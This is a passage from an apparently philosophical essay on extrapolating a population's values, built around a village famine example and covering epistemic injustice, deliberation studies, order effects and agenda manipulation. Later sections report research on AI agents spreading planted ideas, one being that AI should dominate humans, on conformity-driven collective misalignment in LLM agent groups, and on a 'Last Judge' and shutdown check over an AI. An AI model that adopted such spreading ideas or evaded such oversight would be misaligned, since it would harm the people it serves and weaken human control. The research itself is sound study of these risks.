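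Fricker calls the other kind hermeneutical injustice, from the Greek word for interpreting. It occurs when someone can't make an important experience understood, partly because society has kept people like her from helping to shape its shared concepts. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells Fricker's main example. In 1974 Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant at Cornell University, left her job because a distinguished professor kept touching her and the stress had made her ill. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could tell the official only that her reasons were "personal", and the state rejected her claim. The next year she described the professor's behaviour to a women's group, and every member had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it and came up with the name "sexual harassment" for the advertisements.

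Fricker thinks that Wood couldn't fully understand the experience herself. Several critics doubt this, since Wood knew enough to take it to a feminist group. The disagreement matters for a joint extrapolation because an AI that can examine someone's mind may find what she means if she understands her experience but can't explain it to others. If she doesn't understand it yet, the AI may have no finished thought to find.

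Clanchy adds that Wood wouldn't have needed the official to understand her if everyone had received a basic income without giving reasons. Similarly, the headman can feed the strangers before they can explain their situation. That relieves their hunger, but the AI still has to find out what else they want.

### Calm argument and its rivals

Ten years before Fricker's book, the political scientist Lynn Sanders warned in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that fair rules and good arguments might not be enough. Studies of juries had found that women, people who weren't white and poorer people spoke less than other jurors and rarely became foreman. Sanders argued that people seldom state their prejudice as a reason that others could answer. In a passage quoted by Peter Levine, who teaches civic studies, she writes that some people "might be ignored no matter how good their reasons are". She also thought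 that asking for calm, rational and unselfish discussion favours people who already talk that way. This would put a stranger who shouts that her son is dying at a disadvantage to a villager who calmly explains why his barn must stay shut.

Levine takes Sanders's objection seriously, but replies that privileged people often feel no need to give reasons. Autocrats say "Because I said so", and their subjects have long demanded something better. If the headman just announced his decision, the strangers would want more reasoned argument. The objection is therefore most convincing as a case against making calm argument the only way to take part.

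Scudder (2015) groups Sanders with the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, because both think that allowing only rational argument favours those in power. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young opposes the idea that citizens should put their particular loyalties aside and look for what they have in common. In her view, people in different social positions know different things, and a group can correct its biases by hearing what they know. Elsewhere in the book she recommends greeting, rhetoric and narrative alongside argument. Greeting means publicly acknowledging the people you are about to argue with, for instance by thanking strangers for coming. Rhetoric covers the tone, images and emotion that suit a message to its audience. Narrative lets people explain an experience that their listeners haven't had.

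The case for narrative is the strongest, because a story can contain evidence missing from every argument in the village. Greeting does little harm, though a headman can greet people warmly and then ignore them. Rhetoric is riskier, because a rule that allows it also allows the charismatic preacher's rhetoric, and he may be better at it than the strangers. The AI can still apply the dull-speaker test to both sides, but it should first let the strangers speak in their own way, because otherwise they may not get to make a case that the dull speaker could repeat.

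### Who does the talking

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, measured whether people with equal rights to speak use them equally. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, and randomly varied the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Each group had to choose the most just way of redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. The discussions had no moderator and lasted about 25 minutes on average. The researchers recorded each person on a separate track to measure their share of the speaking time, which would have been 20% if everyone had spoken equally.

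| Women in the group | Average woman's share, majority rule | Average man's share, majority rule | Average woman's share, unanimity | Average man's share, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, women in mixed groups reached an equal share of the talking time only when there were four of them. Unanimity helped women who were in the minority, perhaps because a group that needs every vote has to hear from everyone. But it also helped men in the minority, and a lone man among four women talked for 29% of the time. Karpowitz and colleagues checked whether women were quiet because someone else had already expressed their views, and found no sign of this.

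After the discussion, everyone privately named the group's most influential member, and people who had talked more received more votes. In the majority-rule groups, no woman who was the only one in her group received the most votes. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant trace this partly to interruptions. When women were few and the majority ruled, they received more negative interruptions than positive ones, and then both they and others saw them as less influential.

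Each combination of rule and gender mix had only six to ten groups, and all the participants were white, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the pattern complicates the advice to drop unanimity to protect holdouts, because a majority can more easily ignore a lone dissenter when it doesn't need her vote.

Facilitators may be able to close the gender gap. In *Gender Difference in Willingness and Capacity for Deliberation*, Afsahi (2021) tested two methods on students. In one, participants learned each other's views and had to present and defend them for part of the discussion. In the other, they voted after each round for whoever had discussed best, and the facilitator read out the votes and the reasons. Men were more likely to cut others off or dominate the conversation, but both methods eliminated the gap. Afsahi presents this as a proof of concept, so it is too early to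 count on the methods in a village meeting.

Some people stay silent even when a facilitator invites them to speak. In the citizens' panels that the European Union held in 2021 and 2022, many participants held back, particularly women and people with less education. People may stay silent because they think others have a better right to speak, or because they think they know too little to say anything useful. If a facilitator keeps urging people who feel uninformed to speak, they may say something superficial just to end the embarrassment.

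### What an AI could repair

An AI could fix some of this by stipulating that everyone in the model has the same speaking time, is not interrupted and has the background knowledge that makes people feel qualified to speak. But participants could still disbelieve someone they had heard in full, as a villager might disbelieve a stranger.

The AI could correct misjudged credibility by making listeners trust each speaker as much as her past accuracy deserves. This works for claims the AI can check, such as those about the river or the number of sacks. It works less well for moral judgment, where people disagree about who has been right. The AI could also have people discuss the question in unsigned messages. Listeners then can't discount a message out of prejudice against its author, but they also lose evidence, because a description of starvation deserves more weight from someone who is starving.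 The AI could reveal what each speaker has lived through and hide which group she belongs to, although in this village her experiences would usually reveal her group.

Missing concepts differ from missing facts because somebody has to invent them. More facts about Cornell would not have given the official in 1974 a concept that Wood's group had not yet named. A sufficiently clever AI might invent such concepts and teach them to everyone, but it would then be changing people's values directly. Calling the professor's behaviour "harassment" rather than "personal", for example, classes it as a wrong instead of a private matter. It seems safer to let the modelled people invent the concepts, and to make sure that they have the opportunity.

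### Talking separately first

Wood's group had that opportunity because its members had been through similar things and didn't have to convince a sceptic before continuing. Suppose several families in the camp have each received a sack of grain on condition that a child stays to work in the giver's house. The villagers call this kindness. Each mother thinks of it as a private bargain and might never mention it at the meeting. If the mothers talk among themselves, they may discover that it has happened to all of them and give it a name, such as "hunger hire". They can then ask the village to defend it as a general practice.

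There is some support for starting this way. In the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, women talked longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups where women were the majority. *Group Composition and Perceived Influence*, a student thesis on citizens' assemblies, describes a model called ASPIRe, in which people begin in subgroups that share an identity and then join more diverse ones. In 2025, Budapest hosted the first two women-only citizens' assemblies.

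Groups that meet separately may become more extreme, as the like-minded groups in Colorado did. Villagers who meet alone might start calling the strangers "camp thieves" and come back more hostile. This is a reason to hold a joint discussion afterwards, in which each side has to explain its new words to people who don't use them. "Hunger hire" would deserve a place in that discussion if the villagers could learn to recognize cases of it and saw that they had overlooked what these cases have in common. "Camp thieves" would not deserve a place if most of the people it describes have stolen nothing.

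Some members of a group can also be outsiders within it. Clanchy recalls that Betty Friedan wrote in 1963 about an unnamed dissatisfaction among American women. bell hooks later objected that Friedan's "women" were implicitly white and middle-class, which obscured other women's problems. If the AI divided everyone into villagers and strangers, it might group a village servant with her employer even if she has more in common with people in the camp. People in the model should probably form their own groups and be free to join several.

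### Peter's dilemma

*The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, by the philosopher Fabienne Peter, explains why trying to remove every source of inequality before a discussion starts can backfire. A weak standard of equality gives everyone the same general means of taking part, such as political rights and a minimum income, but some people will be unable to use them effectively. A strong standard requires that people can actually take part as equals, so it has to cover matters such as schooling, childhood poverty and whether people's preferences are authentic. People disagree about these matters, and adopting the strong standard settles them before anyone has discussed them.

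One of Peter's examples is an educational programme that helps members of minorities take part in public discussion. Once everyone treats the programme as a condition of fair discussion, minorities find it harder to object that the programme itself is culturally biased. In the village, the AI might teach the strangers about property, contracts and inheritance so that they can follow the debate. By the end, they may no longer think to say that nobody can own food during a famine.

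Peter responds to Joshua Cohen, who thinks that a properly constrained discussion is enough to make its results legitimate. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson suggest solving the problem by letting people revise the constraints too. Peter agrees that people should be able to revise them, but points out that each decision still depends on the constraints in force when people made it. She thinks there are good reasons to prefer the weak standard, even though it leaves some inequality in place.

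An AI that models the discussion can restart it from the beginning, which a real society can't do. It could run the discussion once under the weak standard and several times under strong ones, with different lessons for the strangers each time. If every version reaches the same conclusion, the lessons probably didn't decide it. If the versions disagree, the AI's choice of lessons would settle the question, and the AI shouldn't settle it that way.

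### The people a model knows least

These remedies help the real strangers only if the AI's models resemble them. Yudkowsky concedes that history books seldom contain interviews with ordinary people. An AI that learned about the village from written records might know a great deal about a headman who left letters and speeches, and almost nothing about a woman in the camp. Yudkowsky says the AI might have a complete readout of each person's brain, which would largely solve this problem for the living, but he also allows for an approximate model.

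If the AI fills the gaps with what it knows about other people, the woman in the camp may talk like a villager's idea of her. If it admits its uncertainty, that adds to what Yudkowsky calls spread, so her wishes may count for less. Suppose the villagers and the strangers have equally firm views about the grain, but the AI is 95% sure what each villager thinks and only 60% sure about each stranger. The strangers could then lose influence because nobody wrote down their opinions. This is much like testimonial injustice, even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

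To avoid this, the AI has to distinguish people who are undecided from people it doesn't know well, and ask the second group what they think. A questionnaire might not be enough, since Wood's answer to the official's question was "personal". The AI may need to let the real people in this group talk to each other before it asks them anything.

### Signs of a distorted discussion

Counting minutes and interruptions is a start, but the strangers could speak for half the meeting without affecting anyone. Losing the argument also wouldn't prove that the others had treated them unfairly. A variation on the dull-speaker test would reveal more. The AI would rerun the meeting with a villager reporting, on the same evidence, that fever has broken out in the camp. If people believe the villager but not an equally reliable stranger, prejudice is the most likely explanation. The AI could also look for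 ideas that get no response when a stranger raises them but win support once a villager repeats them.

To detect what nobody said, the AI could ask each modelled person in private what she had wanted to say and why she hadn't. It could also compare the joint meeting with versions in which the strangers talk among themselves first. If "hunger hire" comes up in nearly all of those versions but never in the joint meeting, the strangers' agreement in the joint meeting is weak evidence of what they would accept.

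None of these checks would reveal that the AI had misunderstood the strangers from the start. To detect that, it has to test its predictions on real people and compare its mistakes about villagers with its mistakes about strangers. If its predictions are right nine times out of ten for villagers but only six times out of ten for strangers, it shouldn't treat the modelled strangers' consent as the real strangers' consent.

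## Whether the order of arguments and experiences decides the result

Even if the AI predicts the strangers as accurately as it predicts the villagers, and keeps only legitimate influences in its model, it has to put those influences in some order. Ana might hear about her grandparents' hunger and then visit the camp, or she might first hear that the grain is the children's only store and see no reason to go. If she ends up with different values in the two cases, her values are path-dependent, meaning they depend on the order of arguments, experiences or decisions. This can happen even if nobody tricked, bullied or silenced anyone.

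### Whom Ana meets first

Early experiences partly determine which experiences come later. Suppose Ana starts with two friends, one who lives in the camp and one who guards the barn. Each month she visits one of her friends at random, and he introduces her to someone who shares his outlook. After 98 months she has 100 friends, and the number of them who side with the camp is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99.

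Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Ana's third friend turns an even split into two to one, but her hundredth hardly changes the proportions, so the mix of her friends gradually stabilizes. If the AI ran its model once, it would see Ana settle among people who mostly agree and might conclude that it had found her considered view. A second run could leave her equally settled among friends with the opposite view, even though every introduction in both runs was innocent.

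### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Experiments on moral dilemmas test the effect of order more directly. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. In one pair of dilemmas, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a heavy man into its path, which kills him. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it kills one person. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

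Most people judge pushing the man more harshly than flipping the switch. Those who see Push first tend to condemn flipping the switch as well, whereas those who see Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch and still condemn pushing the man. Among the philosophers, 73% gave the two acts the same rating if they saw Push first, compared with 54% if they saw Switch first. The gap was about the same size in the other two groups.

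Order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. After the dilemmas, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine is the usual justification for treating Push and Switch differently. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of dilemmas to have the same effect, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel's simplest explanation is that philosophers are skilled at finding principles to justify judgments they have already made for other reasons.

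In a follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Some participants saw a new case, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, so nobody has to push him.

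| Participants and cases in the 2015 study | Rated both acts the same, Switch first | Rated both acts the same, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, both pairs | 26% | 56% |

The order effect was no smaller among people told to reflect, or among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand. This surprised the researchers, who had expected order to matter less for people with enough expertise. But the earlier effect on principles did not replicate. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first.

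There is good evidence that order changes people's judgments of particular cases, and much weaker evidence that it changes their principles. A joint extrapolation is mostly concerned with deeper commitments than the ratings participants gave of a boxcar case, typically in under two minutes.

The studies also compared different people who saw the cases in different orders. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such comparisons can't accurately measure how widespread these effects are. A gap of 19 percentage points might mean that about a fifth of philosophers would have answered differently in the other order, or that many more would have, but in opposite directions that mostly cancelled out.

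Andow's *Reliable but not home free* adds that the way a case is presented may change how strongly people hold a moral view without changing the view itself. This matters for CEV because CEV counts the strength of people's wishes as well as their number. If one order left the villagers mildly in favour of sharing and another left them passionately in favour, the AI might act only in the second case.

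### Order effects that are just learning

Horne and Livengood (2017) object in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that sensitivity to order isn't necessarily a fault. They distinguish "genuine ordering effects", which remain after someone has seen everything, from "updating effects", which researchers measure while the person is still going through the material. If Ana judges the second case differently because the first taught her something, she has sensibly updated her view.

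Suppose Ana thinks the strangers are as likely as not to repay a loan of grain. A good report about them triples the odds that they would, and a bad report halves those odds. If she hears the good report first, she is then 75% confident that they would repay, and if she hears the bad one first, she is 33% confident. A researcher who asked her at that point would find a large effect of order. After both reports, she is 60% confident, whichever she heard first.

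Horne and Livengood also describe an experiment by Horne and other colleagues on how a single case can change a general belief. The researchers asked people about the utilitarian principle that we should do whatever produces the most good. Then, among many other dilemmas and distracting questions, they showed them a dilemma about killing one healthy patient to save several others with his organs. Most people reject the killing, even if they had agreed with the principle. Participants became less committed to the principle, and the change lasted at least several hours. This looks more like learning from a counterexample than being confused by the order of the questions.

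Sometimes the order of events carries information. A child who sees his mother laugh and then scowl has seen something different from a scowl followed by a laugh. If the strangers shared their bread before they knew anyone was watching, Ana learns more about them than if they shared it afterwards. An AI that shuffled the events in the camp would give her different evidence.

This reply shows that an order effect measured halfway through is poor evidence of irrationality, but it is less convincing for the boxcar experiments, since experts who already knew these cases probably had little to learn from seeing them again. The researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect only after everyone had seen every case, so a shift there would count as a genuine order effect by Horne and Livengood's definition. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman couldn't reproduce that shift.

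For a joint extrapolation, the AI should therefore compare people only after they have all heard the same arguments and had the same experiences. Even then, it would be harder to say how a rational person should revise her values than how she should revise her beliefs about loans. Ana can calculate how much a report should change her confidence that the strangers will repay, but there is no agreed rule for how much a month in their camp should make her care about them.

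### Three villagers and three questions

A group's decisions can depend on order even when each member is consistent. Suppose Ana, the headman and the miller have to settle three questions about the grain.

| | Does need create a claim? | If need creates a claim, should the village open the store? | Should the village open the store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Headman | Yes | No | No |
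| Miller | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The headman thinks that the strangers have a claim to help, but that the village can meet it by taking them to a town with more food. The miller thinks that need creates no claim, but that if it did, the village would have to open the store. Each person's view makes sense, but the three majority answers contradict one another.

The philosopher Christian List (2002) analysed such cases in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. In the main procedure he considers, a group takes questions one at a time and follows the majority unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, in which case it adopts that answer.

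Whichever question the three villagers settle last, they have to go against the majority's answer to it. If they start with the first two questions in the table, they agree that need creates a claim and that such a claim would open the store. They then have to open it, although two of them are against this. If they start by agreeing that need creates a claim and that the store should stay shut, they have to deny that such a claim would open the store, although two of them think it would. If they leave the question about need until last, they have to deny that need creates a claim.

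List adapts a more extreme example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three members of a government all oppose higher taxes, and all agree that the government can't increase spending on education, health and defence together without raising taxes. Each increase has the support of two members. If they vote on spending first, they commit themselves to a tax rise that none of them wants.

List proves that this procedure can lead to opposite answers on a question exactly when the attitudes it starts from are inconsistent with respect to that question. A single person who finds two valid arguments with opposite conclusions equally plausible may accept whichever she hears first, but CEV's improvements in knowledge and thinking might help her notice the conflict. The problem is harder to fix in a group, because each villager may already be perfectly rational. List shows that if people may hold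 any consistent set of views, all votes count equally and the group must answer every question, no way of combining their votes question by question can always avoid the problem.

Villagers in a real meeting could notice the contradiction and start again. It would be harder to notice in a model that covers generations, because children may come to value what their parents decided by vote. If the first generation decides that need creates a claim, its children may grow up thinking this is obvious and ask only what follows from it. If it decides instead that the store should stay shut, its children may learn that guarding the grain is a virtue.

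### Winning by arranging the choices

The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by arranging the choices people face rather than persuading them. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he gives an example from Pliny the Younger, a Roman senator. The Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a consul who had died in suspicious circumstances. Pliny favoured acquittal, which had more supporters than either punishment but not a majority. The Senate would normally have voted on guilt before the penalty, which would have let the supporters of the two punishments combine to convict, so Pliny proposed a single vote among all three options.

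Pliny's plan failed, because the leader of those who wanted execution switched to banishment, and banishment won. The other senators could see what Pliny had done and respond, but people often can't. In 1977 Michael Levine and Charles Plott described designing the agenda for their flying club's choice of aircraft so that the club would choose the fleet they preferred, which it did. They then found similar effects in laboratory committees.

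Whoever sets the order of a joint extrapolation has this power over everyone in it. In the village, a programmer who wanted the store open would only have to make its opening the last question scheduled. She wouldn't need to lie, hide facts or alter anyone's opinion, and each individual influence would pass every check. The modelled villagers would be in a worse position than Pliny's opponents, because they wouldn't know that another order had been possible.

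Joshua Cohen's conditions for ideal discussion would partly prevent this by letting everyone put items on the agenda. But the villagers would have to discuss the agenda in some order too. A programmer could choose a method of ordering and publish it before seeing any results, so that nobody could keep rerunning the model until the store opened. This would prevent deliberate steering, but the result could still be arbitrary.

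### Keeping what every order produces

The AI could instead run its model with the arguments and experiences in many different orders and keep only the conclusions that recur, treating the differences between runs as part of Yudkowsky's spread. Yudkowsky says that when spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

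The AI couldn't try every order, since even 20 questions can be arranged in more than two billion billion ways, but it could test a random sample instead. If 1,000 orders chosen at random all led to the same conclusion, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all orders would lead to a different one.

How often a conclusion has to recur across the orders matters. The three questions about the grain can be asked in six orders. Three conclusions each follow from four of those orders: need creates a claim, the link between need and the store holds, and the store stays shut. An AI that kept whatever most orders produced would accept all three, which together form the contradiction it started with.

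Ruling out contradictions requires more agreement among the runs. With three linked questions, a conclusion must appear in more than two thirds of the runs. Each conclusion is then missing from fewer than a third of them, so at least one run must contain all three. Because each run is consistent, the three conclusions can't contradict one another. With 100 linked questions, the required share rises to more than 99%. List proves a similar result for votes.

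The drawback is that fewer conclusions survive. In the grain example none do, so the AI would have no conclusion to guide it. That may be the right result when people's views really conflict, but a random selection of orders would also include some very bad ones. In one of them, Ana might hear twenty years of stories about thieving strangers before she met a stranger. If that run counts as much as the others, it could help rule out a conclusion that every sensible order supports.

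### Facts before commitments

The AI could exclude bad orders, but it needs a reason that doesn't depend on where they lead. One good reason to exclude orders that put commitments before facts is that people often defend a commitment against later evidence. If the headman announces that the store will stay shut and then learns that it holds twice as much grain as he thought, he may look for reasons why the extra grain doesn't matter. If he had learned this first, he would have had no position to protect. Putting facts first therefore makes it more likely that people will take them into account, whether the facts favour the strangers or the village.

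Some things also have to come early because people need them to understand what follows. Ana can't weigh an argument about property before she knows what property is.

A rule that principles should come before practical conclusions is harder to defend. In the village, following this rule would lead to opening the store. The rule seems natural because we usually think that conclusions should follow from principles, but moral philosophers disagree about this. Peter Singer, for example, is willing to reject many common intuitions about cases if they conflict with a well-supported principle. Others would treat a strong intuition that the principle gives the wrong answer as a reason to reject it. An AI that always put principles first would be taking Singer's side before the discussion began.

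A rule about facts and commitments also leaves much of the order open. Ana can't visit the camp and guard the barn in the same month, and neither experience obviously should come first. The AI could reduce the effect of the order by letting people reopen every earlier decision once they have seen everything. This would help if their decisions had only reflected the order of the agenda. It would help less if the first experience had changed how they interpreted the second, because they would review both with the attitudes the first gave them.

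### More than one reflective equilibrium

Perhaps several results can be legitimate. Philosophers who use the method of reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), have long faced this question. In this method, you compare your principles with your judgments about particular cases and adjust whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. But there may be several ways to make them fit. The villagers could use this method to resolve their contradiction by giving up the principle about need, the link to the store or the decision to keep it shut.

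Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium but didn't try to answer. He assumed that people who reached one would have roughly the same principles or would divide along a few main lines. In an address a few years later, he allowed that many contrary moral views might remain even if everyone reached a wide equilibrium, one reached after considering alternative moral theories and the arguments for them. Norman Daniels was more hopeful in 1979. He thought that moral views should also have to fit independent theories about, for example, human nature and the role of morality in society, and that this might make some disagreements easier to resolve.

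Richard Brandt objected in the same year that making beliefs coherent doesn't make them credible, since a set of fictions can be coherent too. Multiple equilibria strengthen his objection. If two equally careful people reach opposite conclusions only because they started with different cases, coherence wasn't enough to lead both of them to the truth. Someone who thinks legitimate influences are those that track moral truth should see this as a warning about the whole process. Someone who cares only whether people steered and endorsed their own changes can accept both results, just as she may have to accept the result of a series of small approved steps.

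Accepting several endpoints is easier for Ana than for an AI acting on everyone's behalf. She can live by the values she reached while knowing that she might have reached others. The AI can look for actions that people at every acceptable endpoint would support, even if for different reasons. Rawls later hoped that citizens with different moral outlooks could agree on principles of justice in a similar way. For example, people at one endpoint may want to feed the strangers because people in need have a claim to help, and people at another because hungry neighbours are dangerous. If there is no such action, the AI could leave the decision to the real villagers, who haven't yet followed any of these paths.

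### How large is the problem?

Order effects found in the laboratory may disappear over time. But Michael Otsuka suggests, in a comment under Schwitzgebel's post, that order may have influenced moral philosophy. Philosophers widely accept diverting a trolley onto a loop of track where one person's body stops it from coming round and hitting five others. Otsuka thinks they might have rejected this if they had first met the case alongside one like Push. When he presented such cases to undergraduates in that order, most of those who gave an opinion rejected a version of it. Schwitzgebel replies that a preliminary look at published papers found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they reach.

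A better test would give several hundred people the same arguments and experiences over some months, in randomly assigned orders. Once everyone had finished and had time to reconsider, the researchers would measure what people cared about and how strongly. Two people rarely end up with identical values anyway, so some people would need to share the same order for comparison. If people who had different orders differed no more than people who had the same one, even on questions they cared about, order would be a small problem for individuals.

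For groups, this depends on how often majority answers conflict. There are four consistent ways to answer the three questions about the grain. If each villager were equally likely to hold any of them, majority answers would conflict about 9% of the time in a group of three and about 25% of the time in a very large village. Real opinions aren't spread so evenly. List shows that majority answers don't conflict if people can be lined up, for instance from most to least generous, so that those who accept any given statement are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Ana, the headman and the miller can't be lined up in this way.

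In 2013 List, Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean reported that people's rankings of policy options came closer to fitting on a single scale after deliberative polls, especially on less familiar issues. They studied rankings rather than linked moral questions, so the finding is only suggestive. If the same were true of questions like those about the grain, growing up together would itself remove much of the power to decide the result by choosing the order.

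## Whether a model could apply these tests

An AI would have to run several experiments on its modelled population. It would have to rerun the village in many different orders, swap the preacher for a dull speaker, give Ana a full night's sleep during the meeting, and send her to live with hungry families she dislikes. These experiments assume that an AI can remove an influence from a model and see what difference it made. Programmers could instead forbid some influences from the start, or leave the model unfiltered and let living people reject the result.

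### Forbidding some influences from the start

The simplest filter is a list of channels of influence, such as threats, all-night meetings and sermons, that the programmers leave out before the model starts. They build a village where nobody can make a threat and every meeting ends at sunset. The AI then runs the model and accepts whatever values the villagers end up with. This takes little effort, and nobody in the model gets bullied.

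But people also learn through most channels of influence. If nobody can preach, Ana may never hear about the girl boiling grass for her brothers. If nobody can copy the majority, she has to find out for herself which mushrooms are poisonous. A banned influence may also return in another form, since a preacher who can't give sermons can still tell stories at the well.

A milder version leaves the channel open and warns people about it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with some independence. They planted ideas that lead any agent adopting them to pass them on, such as a devotion to whales or a belief that AI should dominate humans. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. This is a good defence for a team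 of coding agents, but the campaign against slavery also spread because the people it convinced went on to convince others. If the warning worked equally well on people, it might stop moral reformers from persuading the village as well as stopping the preacher.

### Removing one influence and running the model again

The AI could instead investigate influences after running the whole model and recording what people come to value. It would return to the moment before one influence began, remove that influence and run the model forward again, several times if chance plays a part. If people still end up with the same value, the value didn't depend on that influence. If they don't, the influence mattered, but the AI still has to decide whether influences of that kind are legitimate.

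In a hypothetical example from Ana's village, the preacher calls the strangers kin, and his sermons also lead many villagers to visit the camp.

| Run (invented numbers) | Villagers who visit the camp | Villagers who end up in favour of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything happens | 70% | 80% |
| No sermons | 20% | 50% |
| No sermons, but a lottery sends as many villagers to the camp as before | 70% | 75% |
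| Sermons, but no visits | 0% | 45% |
| No sermons and no visits | 0% | 40% |

The first two runs differ by 30 points in support for sharing, and the lottery run suggests that most of this difference didn't come from the sermons themselves. When as many villagers visit the camp without having heard a sermon, support falls by only 5 points. The other 25 points came from what villagers saw in the camp, and the preacher contributed to those by getting them to go. If the AI compared only the first two runs, it might attribute all 30 points to the sermons and mistakenly discard them as the work of a charismatic speaker.

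So removing one influence changes the others, and the AI has to hold those steady to find out what the first one did. But the lottery is a new influence, because it sends people who would never have gone by choice, and some of them may resent the strangers for it. The AI could correct for that too, but each correction takes the model further from anything the villagers would have done.

The test can also miss an influence that has a substitute. If two preachers give much the same sermon, removing either one may leave support at 80%, and the AI would conclude that neither mattered. To catch this, it has to remove combinations of influences, and 20 influences have more than a million combinations.

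*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against judging an influence by whether its effect lasts once it is withdrawn. By that test, if the preacher leaves and the villagers still want to share ten years later, perhaps they learned something from him. De Marzo and colleagues studied groups of agents running on nine language models, with 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step they told one agent what all the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. The agents gave no arguments and had no memory of earlier rounds.

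The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their answer, to a group of 50. The group's opinion flipped and stayed flipped after the stubborn agents were removed. On another pair of opinions, about energy, a group returned to its original view even after the researchers added and then removed 225 stubborn agents.

A simple formula fits most of these results. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

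P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone rejects the first opinion to 1 if everyone accepts it, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agents' own leaning. Suppose the villagers behave this way, with β = 2 and a slight leaning towards sharing, h = 0.1. When the village is evenly split, each villager has a 60% chance of choosing to share, and support grows to about 99%. But if a stubborn faction pushes opposition up to 97% and then leaves, each villager who reconsiders has about a 3% chance of choosing to share, so the opposition lasts.

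An opinion can persist after its cause is gone, even though nobody has learned anything, because each person is now conforming to everyone else. To detect this, the AI would have to hide the neighbours' opinions from each villager and then ask again.

### Letting living people reject the result

In the third design, the AI lets the modelled people influence each other without filtering, and someone alive today, whom Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge, approves or rejects the result. If the Judge rejects it, the programmers switch the AI off or start again with a different procedure, such as extrapolating an idealized generic human. Yudkowsky wants the programmers to be able to stop the AI but not steer it, so he would allow them about three attempts. Picking one result out of three gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he thinks they should be extremely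 reluctant to go through sixteen.

This design needs no theory of legitimate influence. It also avoids the problem of self-ratifying change, because a judge who never lived among the modelled people can reject changes they are content with.

But being an outsider also makes the judge unreliable. The Americans of 1800 whom Yudkowsky imagines looking at the year 2000 would have recoiled from more than interracial marriage. Some would have been outraged that federal law had settled whether Black people were people, a question they thought the white voters of each state should decide. A judge from 1800 who could only accept or reject the whole future might have rejected the end of slavery along with everything else that shocked him.

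The judge might also approve something terrible that looked pleasant. If the villagers had let the strangers starve and then forgotten them, the village might look prosperous and calm. And because the judge answers only yes or no, a rejection doesn't tell the programmers which influence went wrong. Yudkowsky admits the job would be hard. He pictures a judge who sees weeping parents, whose infants the AI has let develop into something other than human adults, and reads wise philosophical justifications for it. He expects that if he wrote down ten dilemmas like this, he wouldn't get all ten right.

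Showing the judge how people arrived at their values would help. Someone from 1800 who had heard former slaves describe their lives might be less horrified by the year 2000. But preparing him could take years, and whoever chose what he heard would be influencing him. We would then have to ask whether that influence was legitimate.

### How language models respond to their peers

Nobody can yet model a village of people in the detail these designs require. The closest anyone has come is to have language models play people and talk to each other.

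In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) measured how much disagreement it takes to change a model's answer. They told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had earlier said yes or no to a question, and that some share of its ten peers had answered the opposite. Each question asked about the model's values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions or intentions on green energy, mandatory vaccination or responsible AI.

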